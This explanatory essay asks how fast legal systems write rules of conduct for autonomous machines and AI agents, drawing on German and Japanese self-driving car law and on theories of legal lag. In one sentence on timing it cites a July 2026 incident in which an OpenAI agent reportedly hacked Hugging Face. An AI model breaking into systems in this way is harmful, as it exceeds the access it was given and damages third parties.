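# Forecasting how fast legal systems write rules of conduct for autonomous machines

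## What counts as a rule of conduct for a machine, and how its arrival is timed

An AI agent is a program that acts for a person with some independence. It compares offers, buys things, agrees to contracts and operates other computer systems. Legislatures have only begun to write rules for such programs, but those in Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and the US states have about fifteen years of experience with rules for self-driving vehicles. That record can help forecast the year in which a country such as Germany will have binding rules on how AI agents must behave.

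As of December 2026, there are several defensible answers to when Germany will have rules of conduct for autonomous machines, mostly because people mean different things by "rules" and by "have". Since 2 August 2026, chatbots and other interactive AI systems in the European Union must inform users that they are dealing with AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). If that counts, Germany already has a rule. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which includes an article on software that concludes contracts for consumers. Parliament and Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply twelve months after the act enters into force, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, so they could not apply before December 2027. No date can be given for rules as complete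 as a traffic code.

### Four things that headlines call regulation

A permission rule makes it lawful to test or operate a machine, usually under a permit. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains one for automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorway-type roads. The manufacturer submits a vehicle for tests, and the national authority must approve the vehicle type if it meets the requirements. The counterpart for AI agents is looser because the customer gives the permission. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act, under which a consumer must choose on first use whether to confirm every contract the agent proposes, only some (such as those above a set price), or none.

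Liability rules settle who pays for harm. *Model State Automated Driving Law* (Smith, 2017), a draft statute by the US law professor Bryant Walker Smith that no legislature has enacted, would make the company that vouches for an automated vehicle at registration liable for traffic violations as a driver would be. The company would also carry insurance that covers injuries regardless of fault. For AI agents, the nearest example is a court ruling. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, the shopping agent of the AI company Perplexity. According to Legal 500, the court held that under the main US anti-hacking statute, the user who directs the agent is the person who accesses Amazon's systems. The ruling covers one statute at an early stage of one case, but it determines whose act the access was, which is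 the first thing a liability rule has to establish.

A rule of conduct is a binding rule on what a machine must or must not do while it operates. For example, Regulation 157 requires the system to keep a car travelling at 60 km/h at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front. For AI agents, Article 26(4)(b) of the Digital Fairness Act would be another. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has any other conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even when the consumer has switched confirmations off.

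Finally, makers can have duties to test, monitor or report. The UN adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), they require rigorous testing, audited safety governance, continuous monitoring and data recording from manufacturers. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been responsible for enforcing duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the kind on which agents run. Xinhua lists documentation, copyright policies and summaries of training content, plus measures against risks such as loss of human control for the most advanced models.

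One way to tell a rule of conduct from a maker's duty is to look at how each is breached. A car that follows another too closely breaks a rule of conduct at a particular time and place. A manufacturer can breach a testing duty even if its car never makes a driving error. A country may therefore have many regulations on autonomous machines but very few on what the machines may do.

McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) point out in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* that road law long ago split into rules for manufacturers and rules for drivers. In their example, the manufacturer has to build brakes to a detailed specification but need not ensure that anyone presses the pedal at the right time. The driver has to brake when necessary but need not know how the brakes work. When software does the driving, there is no human driver for the second set of rules to apply to, so lawmakers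 have to choose a responsible entity, often the manufacturer, and give it duties like the driver's.

Lawmakers can write a rule of conduct for a machine in one sentence. Under paragraph 5.1.2 of the United Nations regulation, the system must comply with the traffic rules of the country it is in. In Smith's softer version, the provider takes reasonable steps to ensure reasonable compliance. Either clause is a binding rule of conduct that incorporates the whole traffic code for human drivers by reference. Such a clause is easy to write and can arrive early, but it leaves the difficult work undone.

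### Statutes, regulations, standards and soft law

A legislature passes a statute, and a ministry or agency then makes regulations under powers that a statute gives it. For example, Article 10(3) of the Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission add to a list of banned interface designs without going back to Parliament and Council. A framework statute sets the scheme and leaves most of the detail to later regulations.

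Confusingly, an "EU regulation" is itself an act of the legislature. It applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive tells each state to pass its own law. The Digital Fairness Act would turn an existing directive, with its 27 national versions, into a regulation. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog argues that the real motive is enforcement, since the Commission can itself enforce only provisions that apply directly. The change would also affect when rules start, because a rule that comes from a directive starts in Germany when Germany acts, while one that comes from a regulation starts on the same day in every member state.

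UN vehicle rules have a similar split. Regulation 157 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The rules the UN adopted in June 2026 include a "global technical regulation", which takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, as the law firm Sidley noted before the vote in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

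A mandatory standard is a technical document that companies must follow by law. China is drafting mandatory national standards for automated driving that add more detailed technical requirements to the UN text, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Soft law covers guidelines, codes of practice and voluntary standards that no court enforces directly. More than 180 organisations have signed the voluntary code that accompanies the EU's transparency duties. Soft law sometimes becomes binding, as would happen if the Digital Fairness Act turned guidance that the Commission issued in 2021 into law. Since the question asks about binding rules, a forecaster should date the rule's arrival from the act, not the guidance.

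### Levels of driving automation

The best-known piece of soft law for vehicles is the scale from 0 to 5 in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a recommended practice published by the engineering body SAE International. The US Department of Transportation adopted the scale (ANSI, 2018). A person drives at Levels 0 to 2, with help on either steering or speed at Level 1 and on both at Level 2. From Level 3 up, the car has an automated driving system, hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. At Level 3, a person may still have to take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system needs no person within its stated conditions, and a Level 5 system has no such conditions.

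Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* notes that the levels describe individual features rather than whole cars, so one car might offer Level 3 in a motorway jam and Level 2 everywhere else. The lane keeping systems under Regulation 157 are Level 3. They can hand control back to the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond, they must carry out a manoeuvre to minimise risk, such as a stop.

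The level of automation matters for timing because a Level 3 law can leave much of the existing law on drivers in place. A licensed person is still in the seat at Level 3, but is no longer needed at Level 4. A country's "first law on self-driving cars" may cover only Level 3.

### Why a rule for drivers has to be restated

Under section 4(1) of the German traffic code, for example, a driver behind another vehicle must generally keep a "sufficient distance", enough to stop safely if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. Human drivers can follow this rule by judging the gap by eye, and if there is a crash, a court decides afterwards whether the gap was sufficient.

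A test engineer cannot check whether a car keeps a safe following distance without knowing how hard the car in front might brake, how quickly the one behind reacts and whether the road is wet. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) tried to put German motorway rules into formal logic and found that the assumed braking force has no clear definition and may change with the road surface. They first rewrote each rule as "always, if this situation holds, then this must be true", with the exceptions moved into the "if" part. They then attached something measurable to every term, which required choices that the legislator never made. For example, the code allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed. Courts had interpreted this as a difference of 10 km/h for trucks, so the researchers used 10 km/h for cars as well, for lack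 of a better figure.

Regulation 157 restates the distance rule as a formula. The minimum distance is the vehicle's speed multiplied by a time gap, and a table gives the gap for each speed:

d_min = v × t

At 60 km/h, or 16.67 metres per second, the gap for a car is 1.6 seconds, which gives the 26.7 metres mentioned above. For heavy lorries and buses it is 2.4 seconds, or 40 metres. With these figures, anyone with a test track can check whether the system passed. The system's planner can use the rule too. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) notes that software can enforce a rule directly once someone has written it as an inequality of this sort.

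The number is still a choice. German learner drivers are taught a rule of thumb of half the speedometer reading in metres, which gives 30 metres at 60 km/h. The formula also applies only up to 60 km/h. The United Nations raised the permitted speed to 130 km/h in later amendments, but above 60 km/h the system must follow the minimum distances of the country it drives in. In Germany, that again means a "sufficient" distance.

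Other rules are hard to translate for different reasons. The British Highway Code requires drivers to use their mirrors effectively, and McLachlan and colleagues ask what that could mean for a car whose sensors look straight backwards. They also ask who takes over the driver's duty to make sure children's seat belts are fastened. The car could refuse to move, or the duty could pass to an adult passenger, but a legislator has to make that decision, not an engineer.

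AI agents raise the same problem in a less physical form. A human agent owes loyalty to the person who engaged them, and courts judge loyalty case by case. Legal 500 treats Article 26(4)(b) as that duty rewritten as a product specification, and the comparison holds up well. A tester can check whether there was a payment, and whether the agent disclosed it and waited for approval. But an agent with no conflict of interest that chooses badly for its user would pass this test, so here too the restated rule is narrower than the original.

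### When the clock starts and when it stops

A legal lag is the time between a stated event in a technology's history and a stated legal event. Both ends need naming.

Measuring from the first public demonstration gives the longest lags, but that date is hard to pin down because a staged demonstration can precede a usable product by decades. First commercial use is easier to date. For vehicles, though, paid service on public roads often has to wait for a permission rule, so the law partly determines the start date. Shopping agents needed no such permission, and Comet was already the subject of a lawsuit before the Commission made its proposal.

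If lawmakers mostly react to trouble, it is natural to start timing from the first serious incident. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, think that regulators of automated vehicles often react this way, and cite mandatory incident reports, investigations and software recalls. For AI agents, one candidate is the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Which incidents count as serious is a judgement that people tend to make in hindsight.

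The first bill is a useful starting point for measurement because it has an official date. But measuring from there leaves out the years before anyone had drafted anything, which may be most of the wait in some countries.

Newspapers report the first statute, but the first detailed rules may come into force years later, particularly after a framework statute. First enforcement comes later still and is hard to date. In November 2026 the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Some would count that as enforcement, while others would wait for a fine.

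The measured lag for the EU's AI Act depends heavily on which events start and end the clock. The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, a little over three years later. The requirement that chatbots identify themselves took effect in August 2026, after more than five years. Requirements for high-risk AI built into regulated products, which the EU has postponed, will apply from August 2028, after more than seven. If the clock starts at the Hugging Face incident instead, the lag to entry into force is negative, because the act was already in force almost two years earlier.

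The arrival dates of vehicle rules are similarly spread out. The United Nations dates Regulation 157's entry into force to 22 January 2021, and The Straits Times gives January 2027 for the rules on fully driverless vehicles. The arrival of UN rules for self-driving cars could therefore be dated to 2021 or 2027, depending on which rules are meant.

The right pair of dates depends on the purpose. A company that must redesign a product needs the date on which detailed rules of conduct apply. For AI agents, that date is also the closest match to the question about Germany.

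### Reference classes, base rates and censored cases

Forecasters often approach a new case by first choosing a set of past cases, called the reference class. The base rate is how often the event happened in that class within a given time, such as the share of countries that had a statute ten years after the first bill. Forecasters then adjust this rate for whatever is unusual about the new case.

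Most of the argument is about which cases belong in the reference class. Vehicles seem comparable to AI agents because software took over a task that the law had assigned to people, but the comparison seems weaker because cars can kill bystanders and already had licences, number plates and traffic police. Trading algorithms might be closer to an agent that signs contracts. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer examples. There are only five vehicle records, and they are not fully independent, because Xinhua names China, the European Union, Britain, the United States and Japan among the joint developers of the same global technical regulation.

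A censored case is one in which the event has not happened by the date of measurement. The United States has no federal statute on automated driving, so only a minimum is known for its lag. Dropping such cases makes law look faster than it is, because the slow countries vanish from the sample. Treating today as the finishing date also makes it look faster. The sound approach is to keep each case and record its lag as "at least this long". For detailed rules on how AI agents buy and contract, Germany is a censored case, as is every other EU member state that is waiting for the Digital Fairness Act.

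## Theories of why law lags behind technology

Most writers on law and technology would expect Germany still to be waiting for its rules on AI agents, a delay they usually call the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, explains in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that the problem arises when a technology develops and affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. Other theorists explain the delay differently, and some deny that it is a problem. Each theory implies a different sequence of events, which forecasters can check against the record on autonomous vehicles.

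### Faster technology, slower rulemaking

The pacing problem combines the claims that technology is speeding up and that lawmaking is slowing down. As evidence for the first, Technology Liberation Front, a US blog on technology policy, points to the steady growth of computing power and to how easily engineers combine existing inventions into new ones. It also quotes the writer Larry Downes, who argued in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". If Downes is right, the gap between technology and law widens even if lawmaking does not slow down.

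The best-developed explanation of the slowdown concerns US federal agencies. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) takes it from the administrative lawyer Thomas McGarity. An agency that wants to issue a rule must analyse its costs and benefits, assess its environmental effects, satisfy reviewers elsewhere in the executive branch and prepare for lawsuits. Agency lawyers can veto any part they expect a judge to strike down, so staff write the rule to survive a legal challenge that may never come. After going through this once, an agency is reluctant to reopen the rule when the technology changes. McGarity called the result ossification. Agencies respond by issuing guidance documents and bringing individual enforcement actions, which require less procedure.

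Scarce expertise adds to the delay. Dickinson cites Marchant's view that no existing agency has the legal authority, knowledge and money to regulate any emerging technology comprehensively, which is one reason officials turn to the regulated industry for advice. Scholars dispute how much ossification slows agencies, and Dickinson cites a 2012 article that defends the idea against a paper that had tested it.

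Marchant's own answer is soft law, which governments can issue and abandon more easily than formal regulation. He notes in the Carnegie Council essay that more than a dozen governments had published guidelines for autonomous vehicles by 2021, and that companies have a reason to follow them because doing so may help them avoid formal regulation. But when he and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI, they found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance.

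Theories of legal lag support more specific predictions than a long delay, to which Nevada's 2011 statute on autonomous vehicles looks like a counterexample. If procedural ossification is the cause, most of the delay should fall between the statute and the detailed regulations, and it should be longest where agencies face the heaviest review. Guidelines should also appear before binding rules. If the gap is also widening, countries should take longer to write rules for Level 4 vehicles than they took for Level 3. A country that passed its statute late but issued its regulations promptly afterwards would be evidence against ossification, even if it was slow overall.

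### Collingridge's dilemma

Besides speed, another obstacle is a lack of early knowledge. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a society can control a technology easily only while it knows too little to do so well. Technology Liberation Front quotes him as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harm is clear, the technology is part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a new technology is still changing, and its effects appear only once people have built it into products, deployed it widely and come to depend on it.

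Even the people who invent a technology can misjudge which of its risks will matter. In 1975 leading biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. They worried that a modified bacterium might escape from a laboratory, and they recommended matching levels of containment. *CRISPR Democracy*, by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the scientists left deliberate release out of their discussions because they felt unable to assess its risks. Deliberate release was later the subject of the worldwide fight over genetically modified crops.

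Legislators have made similar mistakes in binding law. The US Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to catch hackers who broke into sensitive computers, and later extended it to practically any machine connected to the internet. As Dickinson recounts, this left courts arguing for decades over whether an employee who broke an office computer policy had committed a federal offence, until the Supreme Court said no in 2021. The Ninth Circuit considered Perplexity's shopping agent under the same act in August 2026.

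Collingridge wanted decisions that people could easily correct once they turned out to be wrong. For a statute, this might mean an expiry date or a compulsory review. Technology Liberation Front instead reads the Collingridge dilemma as an implicit argument for controlling technologies early.

For vehicles, the dilemma implies that the first statutes will come early but regulate features that turn out not to matter, and that legislators will have to amend them once real services provide information the drafters could not have had. The content of each amendment is therefore relevant evidence, as well as its timing. If commercial services ran for years under an unamended early act, that would be evidence against the theory. Vehicles are a fairly mild case, because a government that requires approval before a car goes on the road can keep numbers small while it learns, whereas shopping agents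 reached customers without any such approval.

### Four problems inside one lag

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, argues that new technology lets people do new things, and that this causes four kinds of legal problems. She objects to comparing the pace of law and technology, which suggests a single gap to measure, because neither is at a measurable stage of progress.

Sometimes a new activity needs its own law. For example, a duty to record whether the person or the system was driving at the time of a crash would have been pointless before cars could drive themselves.

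It can be unclear how an old rule applies to a new technology. The Illinois courts first treated a railway line as a public thoroughfare and later as private property, and the railway won both times. With a self-driving car, the uncertainty is over who counts as the driver. But existing rules sometimes clearly cover a new machine. Bennett Moses retells Oliver Wendell Holmes's story of a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a case about a butter churn because he found no law of churns, although general law covered it.

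An old rule may also be clear but fit new technology badly. A ban on vehicles in a park, meant to keep the park quiet and safe, would cover a silent car that bounced harmlessly off people but not a noisy one that hovered overhead. The British duty to use mirrors is a similarly bad fit for a car with rear-facing sensors. Finally, the facts behind a rule may disappear, as they would for a drink-driving law if no person drove.

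These problems need different remedies, which take different amounts of time. A court can settle a legal uncertainty in one judgment. Courts can also adapt judge-made rules, as many US courts did when the rules of evidence would have excluded computer printouts. Usually, only the legislature can change a statute that clearly forbids a useful machine. Some outdated rules do no harm, so nobody hurries to repeal them.

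The pace of lawmaking also depends on who complains. A manufacturer whose car is illegal has money and a strong motive to lobby, while people who might be harmed by gaps in the rules on machine behaviour are scattered and may not know they are at risk. Dickinson argues more generally that organised interests shape technology law. Together with Bennett Moses's classification, this suggests that legislatures will pass permission rules well before rules of conduct. A country that wrote detailed rules of conduct first would be evidence against this.

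Bennett Moses also doubts that careful drafting can spare legislators from revising laws as technology changes. A law could require anti-lock brakes, but that would disadvantage any better brake. Requiring every car to stop within a set distance on a wet road would disadvantage a car that avoided harm without stopping quickly. Requiring everyone to act so as to preserve human life would be too general for any engineer to use. The more general the rule, the more future inventions it accommodates and the less guidance it gives. The following distances in Regulation 157 are about as specific as the stopping-distance rule, so one would expect them to need revision, whereas the clause requiring the system to obey local traffic rules can stay as it is.

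### Law as a cause of technology

Jasanoff, who directs Harvard's programme in science and technology studies, rejects the idea that law follows technology. In her abstracts for the University of Oxford's *The Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26* (2025), she argues that law and science jointly shape what people regard as possible and desirable, which she calls co-production. She adds that the belief that law can never keep up benefits scientists and companies, because it makes them seem entitled to regulate themselves. According to the CRISPR article, many US biologists made a display of self-regulation after Asilomar to avoid legislation, and the tactic worked.

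Jasanoff, in *Law, Science, and Technology*, names patents and liability for accidents among the conditions under which people invent. UTS (2026) likewise argues that law affects which technologies get built, by whom and on whose terms. A company deciding where to test a driverless car, and whether to keep a steering wheel in it, has to consider the law before it finishes the design.

If this theory is right, we would expect companies to open autonomous vehicle services where permission came first, and to design vehicles to fit legal categories. For example, a Level 3 car keeps a licensed person in the driver's seat who can take over. The theory would look weak if the same systems appeared at about the same time in countries with very different laws.

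In the earlier essay *Governing innovation*, Jasanoff accepts that regulation comes into play only after designers have made important choices, which narrows the disagreement. So regulation can lag even if law as a whole does not, and it still makes sense to ask when Germany will have rules of conduct for AI agents.

### General law and the value of waiting

Dickinson agrees that legislation is slow, but thinks the usual mistake is to legislate at all. In his history of the printing press, comic books and lifts, people first marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then demand laws against it. These laws become outdated; Minnesota, for example, once required lift operators to hold a licence, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Meanwhile, courts had handled lift accidents by asking whether the owner had taken reasonable care, as they would with any other danger.

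Dickinson thinks courts can handle self-driving cars in the same way. If the design was defective, product liability applies; if a human driver was careless, negligence does. The difficult case is a car that swerves to avoid a nonexistent obstacle, for reasons nobody can find in its software. Dickinson offers several answers. One is to hold the manufacturer liable without proof of fault. Another is to apply an old doctrine that lets a court presume carelessness when that kind of accident ordinarily happens only through negligence. US plaintiffs relied on it against Toyota over cars that accelerated suddenly, and a court let the litigation proceed although their expert could not identify a precise software fault. Under a third proposal, from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, an AI system would count as reasonable if it caused less harm than the weighted average of all the people and machines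 doing the same task.

Dickinson's argument is a good case against special liability rules, but a weaker one against rules of conduct. A verdict comes after a crash, and other manufacturers can learn from it roughly what to avoid, but it does not give an approval authority a distance to measure on a test track. He prefers broad standards, such as reasonableness, to exact rules, because judges can adapt them as facts change, but he grants that most drivers would rather have a posted speed limit. The engineers who tried to formalise "sufficient distance" needed a number for much the same reason. Dickinson's argument also relies on the common law, in which judges develop much of the law themselves, so it applies less directly to Germany, where the traffic code is legislation.

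Dickinson accepts that new technology sometimes needs new law, usually to clarify how the old law applies. This view therefore predicts that autonomous vehicles can operate, and injured people can recover damages, without a dedicated statute. The prediction would fail if companies held back because there was no such statute, or if courts could not resolve the claims.

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, defends delay on different grounds. He borrows from finance the idea of a real option, the right but not the obligation to invest later, when more is known. A regulator who holds off keeps an option of this kind. Some invented figures show how it works. Suppose a rule is worth 10 if a machine turns out to be dangerous and costs 6 if it turns out to be safe, with even odds. Adopting it now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. A legislature could instead wait a year, learn the answer and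 adopt the rule only if the machine is dangerous. If h is the harm a dangerous machine does in that year, waiting is worth:

0.5 × (10 − h)

This is more than 2 as long as h is below 6, so waiting can be better even when some harm occurs in the meantime. The calculation assumes that the legislature can still act a year later at the same cost, which Collingridge denied. Rinehart replies to people who fear the delay that regulators already have tools, including product recalls and consumer protection law.

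If legislatures delay because they are waiting for information, they should act when they get it, including from an accident. Dickinson's cycle of fear also predicts action after an incident. Successful trials, however, should prompt action only if legislatures are waiting to learn, not if they act out of fear. Uber's fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 is a natural test for both explanations because its date is certain. A cluster of laws soon after it would suggest a reaction, unless legislators had already drafted them.

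### Causes without dates

These theories explain what speeds up or slows down lawmaking, but rarely how long anything takes. None gives a figure such as seven years from first bill to first regulation. The historical cases they draw on include some dates, from which one can work out rough durations.

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Railway brakes and couplers, US (Bennett Moses) | 1842: a court leaves the risk of accidents with workers | 1893: Congress requires safety equipment | 51 |
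| Passenger lifts, Minnesota (Dickinson) | 1857: a New York shop installs the first one | 1901: operators in large cities need a licence | 44 |
| Proof of fatherhood, California (Bennett Moses) | 1930s: courts start to hear blood-test evidence | 1980: the legislature lets blood tests rebut a husband's presumed fatherhood | 41–50 |
| Computer misuse, US (Dickinson) | 1986: Congress passes the act | 2021: the Supreme Court narrows it | 35 |
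| Nanotechnology, US (Carnegie Council) | about 2006: experts debate the need for binding rules | no specific law by 2021 | at least 15 |

Averaging these lags would be a mistake because scholars write about technologies that caused trouble, and nobody collects the ones that didn't, such as the butter churn. The start dates are also debatable. President Harrison urged Congress to act on railway brakes in 1891, and the law took two years if measured from his speech. Dickinson calls the legal response to lifts swift, yet the lift statutes he dates are from 1901 and 1919.

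Nanotechnology is a censored case, and theorists can read it in opposite ways. Marchant presents the missing statute as a sign of how slowly legislatures move. Someone who shares Dickinson's view could say that general law was enough and no statute was needed. The absence of a federal statute on automated driving in the United States can be read in the same two ways. Choosing between them requires looking at what happened in the meantime, particularly whether companies could run services and whether injured people could get compensation.

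## Germany and Japan: amending the traffic code in stages

Germany and Japan regulated self-driving cars by amending existing laws rather than writing a separate code. Germany's Bundestag added sections to the Road Traffic Act, which dates from 1909, and Japan's Diet amended the two acts that already governed drivers and vehicles. Both countries first covered Level 3, which still requires a licensed person behind the wheel, and turned to driverless vehicles a few years later. Each statute left details to ministries or the United Nations, and manufacturers could do little with it until those bodies had supplied them.

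| Statute | Bill | Vote in parliament | In force | First approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, Level 3 | February 2017 | March 2017 | 21 June 2017 | December 2021: Mercedes-Benz, motorway traffic up to 60 km/h |
| Germany, Level 4 | February 2021 | May 2021 | 28 July 2021 | November 2022: cars that park themselves in an airport garage |
| Japan, Level 3 | March 2019 | May 2019 | April 2020 | November 2020: Honda, motorway traffic jams |
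| Japan, Level 4 | March 2022 | April 2022 | 1 April 2023 | May 2023: three electric carts in Eiheiji |

### A treaty that requires a driver

Germany is a party to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968, under which every moving vehicle must have a driver who can control it at all times. Bennett Moses thought that usually only a legislature could fix this kind of problem, in which a clear old rule blocks a useful machine. A treaty is harder to change than a statute because no single parliament can amend it.

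The parties to the convention have loosened the requirement twice. An amendment in force since March 2016 allows systems that influence how a vehicle drives if they conform to UN vehicle regulations, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. Under Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, a vehicle counts as having a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with a country's technical rules and its law on operating such systems, but only within that country.

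Germany legislated for driverless vehicles between the two amendments, when the convention still required a driver. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2021), cites a September 2018 resolution by the UN's Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, the working group responsible for the convention. The government interpreted the convention, and the 1949 Geneva Convention to which Japan belongs, as allowing driverless vehicles if a person can deactivate them, even from outside the vehicle and at any distance.

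The bill therefore created the "technical supervisor", a natural person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve certain manoeuvres. Its stated reason for the role is compatibility with international rules. The German rule that a driverless vehicle must let a human deactivate it at any time therefore comes from a treaty written for human drivers. The rule is still in the act, although the treaty arguably no longer requires it since the addition of Article 34 bis.

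### The 2017 act, a permission nobody could use

Section 1a of Germany's Road Traffic Act, added in 2017, makes it lawful to operate a car with an automated driving function if the driver uses the function as intended. The person who switches the system on remains the driver in law. Under Section 1b, drivers may turn away from the traffic and the controls, but they must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system prompts them to or when the conditions for using it obviously no longer hold.

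The act also set requirements for the equipment, which must be able to follow the traffic rules that apply to driving and must let the driver override it at any time. It must recognise when a person needs to take over and give notice "with sufficient time in reserve", which an engineer can test only by choosing a number of seconds.

The act had no immediate effect because section 1a(3) limits it to systems that are described in international regulations applicable in Germany or that hold an EU exemption for new technology, and in 2017 there was no such regulation. The legislators had asked the transport ministry to evaluate the new sections after the end of 2019. The report, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (Bundestag, 2021), reached parliament in April 2021 and had no use to evaluate, because the authorities had not approved any vehicles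 under section 1a. As far as the government knew, no manufacturer had applied and nobody had tried the exemption.

Germany could not solve this with a technical rule of its own. According to the evaluation report, EU law already governs the approval of ordinary cars and leaves member states no room for national requirements. The details had to come from the EU or the UN, and the report describes the UN's drafting as comparatively slow because so many countries take an interest in the subject. This delay resembles the ossification McGarity describes, in which accumulated procedure slows US agencies, but it arose in an international committee rather than in the German ministry.

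UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which entered into force on 22 January 2021, supplied the missing detail. That December, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under it. The system worked up to 60 km/h, the regulation's limit at the time. This supports Jasanoff's view that law shapes what companies build, since no regulation yet covered a system for faster traffic.

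The limit did not last. By April 2021, less than three months after the regulation took effect, Germany had submitted proposals to raise it to 130 km/h and to allow lane changes. The general requirement in section 1a, that the system be able to comply with traffic rules, has stood since 2017. One would expect both outcomes from Bennett Moses's argument that specific rules go out of date sooner than general ones.

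### The 2021 act, rules for a vehicle with nobody driving

The government sent its second bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, on 12 February 2021 and marked it as especially urgent. No accident had prompted the bill. Under the heading "alternatives", the government wrote that there were none, because further waiting would endanger Germany's leading position in the technology. This reasoning fits neither Dickinson's cycle of fear nor Rinehart's regulator who waits until more is known.

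EU vehicle law had been an obstacle to national rules at Level 3, so the government had to explain why it was not one at Level 4. The bill points out that the EU rules on vehicle approval assume a person at the controls, with requirements for a driver's seat, steering gear and field of view. A shuttle bus with none of these might legally be "a robot" rather than a motor vehicle in the EU sense, so national rules could apply to it. Level 4 was technically harder than Level 3, but this gap in EU law is one reason the national rules for it became usable sooner.

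Under section 1e(1), a driverless vehicle may operate if it meets the technical requirements, holds an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, stays within an operating area that the responsible authority has approved, and has an ordinary registration. Previously, developers needed exemptions from each federal state concerned to test a vehicle. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists a central approval system among the aims of the reform.

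Section 1e(2) of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, sets out the rules of conduct as ten abilities that the vehicle's equipment must have. This wording makes the rules resemble duties on the manufacturer, because the manufacturer must declare that the vehicle has these abilities and the authority checks them before the vehicle goes on the road. But their content concerns behaviour in traffic. According to the English summary in the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2021), the equipment must be able to "independently comply with the traffic regulations".

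This is the same technique as the one-sentence clause on traffic rules in Regulation 157. If the software cannot follow a rule at some location, perhaps because the rule depends on communication between road users, the bill excludes that location from the vehicle's operating area. It gives level crossings without barriers and roads next to field and forest tracks as possible examples. German legislators could allow driverless vehicles without first translating every traffic rule into numbers, because the operator and the local authority can choose roads where the untranslated rules rarely matter.

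The second main rule is that the vehicle must bring itself into a "minimal-risk condition" when it cannot continue properly. Section 1d(4) defines this as a standstill "at the safest possible place" with the hazard lights on. The equipment must do this

- when it could continue only by breaking traffic law,
- when it reaches the limits of its abilities or the edge of its operating area, or develops a fault that impairs its driving,
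- when the supervisor or a passenger deactivates it, and
- when its radio link fails or someone gains unauthorised access to it.

The government's draft definition mentioned only the safety of other road users and third parties. The Bundestag added the people in the vehicle and let them deactivate it, as the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) records. According to the bill's explanatory memorandum, a safe stop need not be an emergency stop, because how the vehicle should react depends on the severity of the fault and the traffic.

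A driverless vehicle that strictly obeyed traffic rules would get stuck in situations that people resolve every day. In the bill's example, something blocks one lane of a two-lane road with a solid centre line. Human drivers check for oncoming traffic and go round. A driverless vehicle must stop, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor data on the situation. If the supervisor approves the manoeuvre, the vehicle carries it out itself. The vehicle's equipment must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and reject it if it would endanger people. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly and may be responsible for several at once.

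The act also answers the question that McLachlan and colleagues asked about children's seat belts. Section 1f requires the registered keeper, usually the company that runs the service, to take precautions so that people follow such rules. The vehicle has no duty to enforce them. According to the bill, the keeper can pass its task to passengers, the supervisor or someone else.

### Unavoidable collisions and the ethics commission

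The best-known German rule of conduct concerns accidents the vehicle can no longer avoid. Its accident-avoidance system must be designed to prevent and reduce damage. If the system cannot avoid harming something the law protects, it must give human life the highest priority, so it should hit a parked van rather than a cyclist. If the only choice is between human lives, it must make "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The bill names age, sex and physical or mental constitution as examples.

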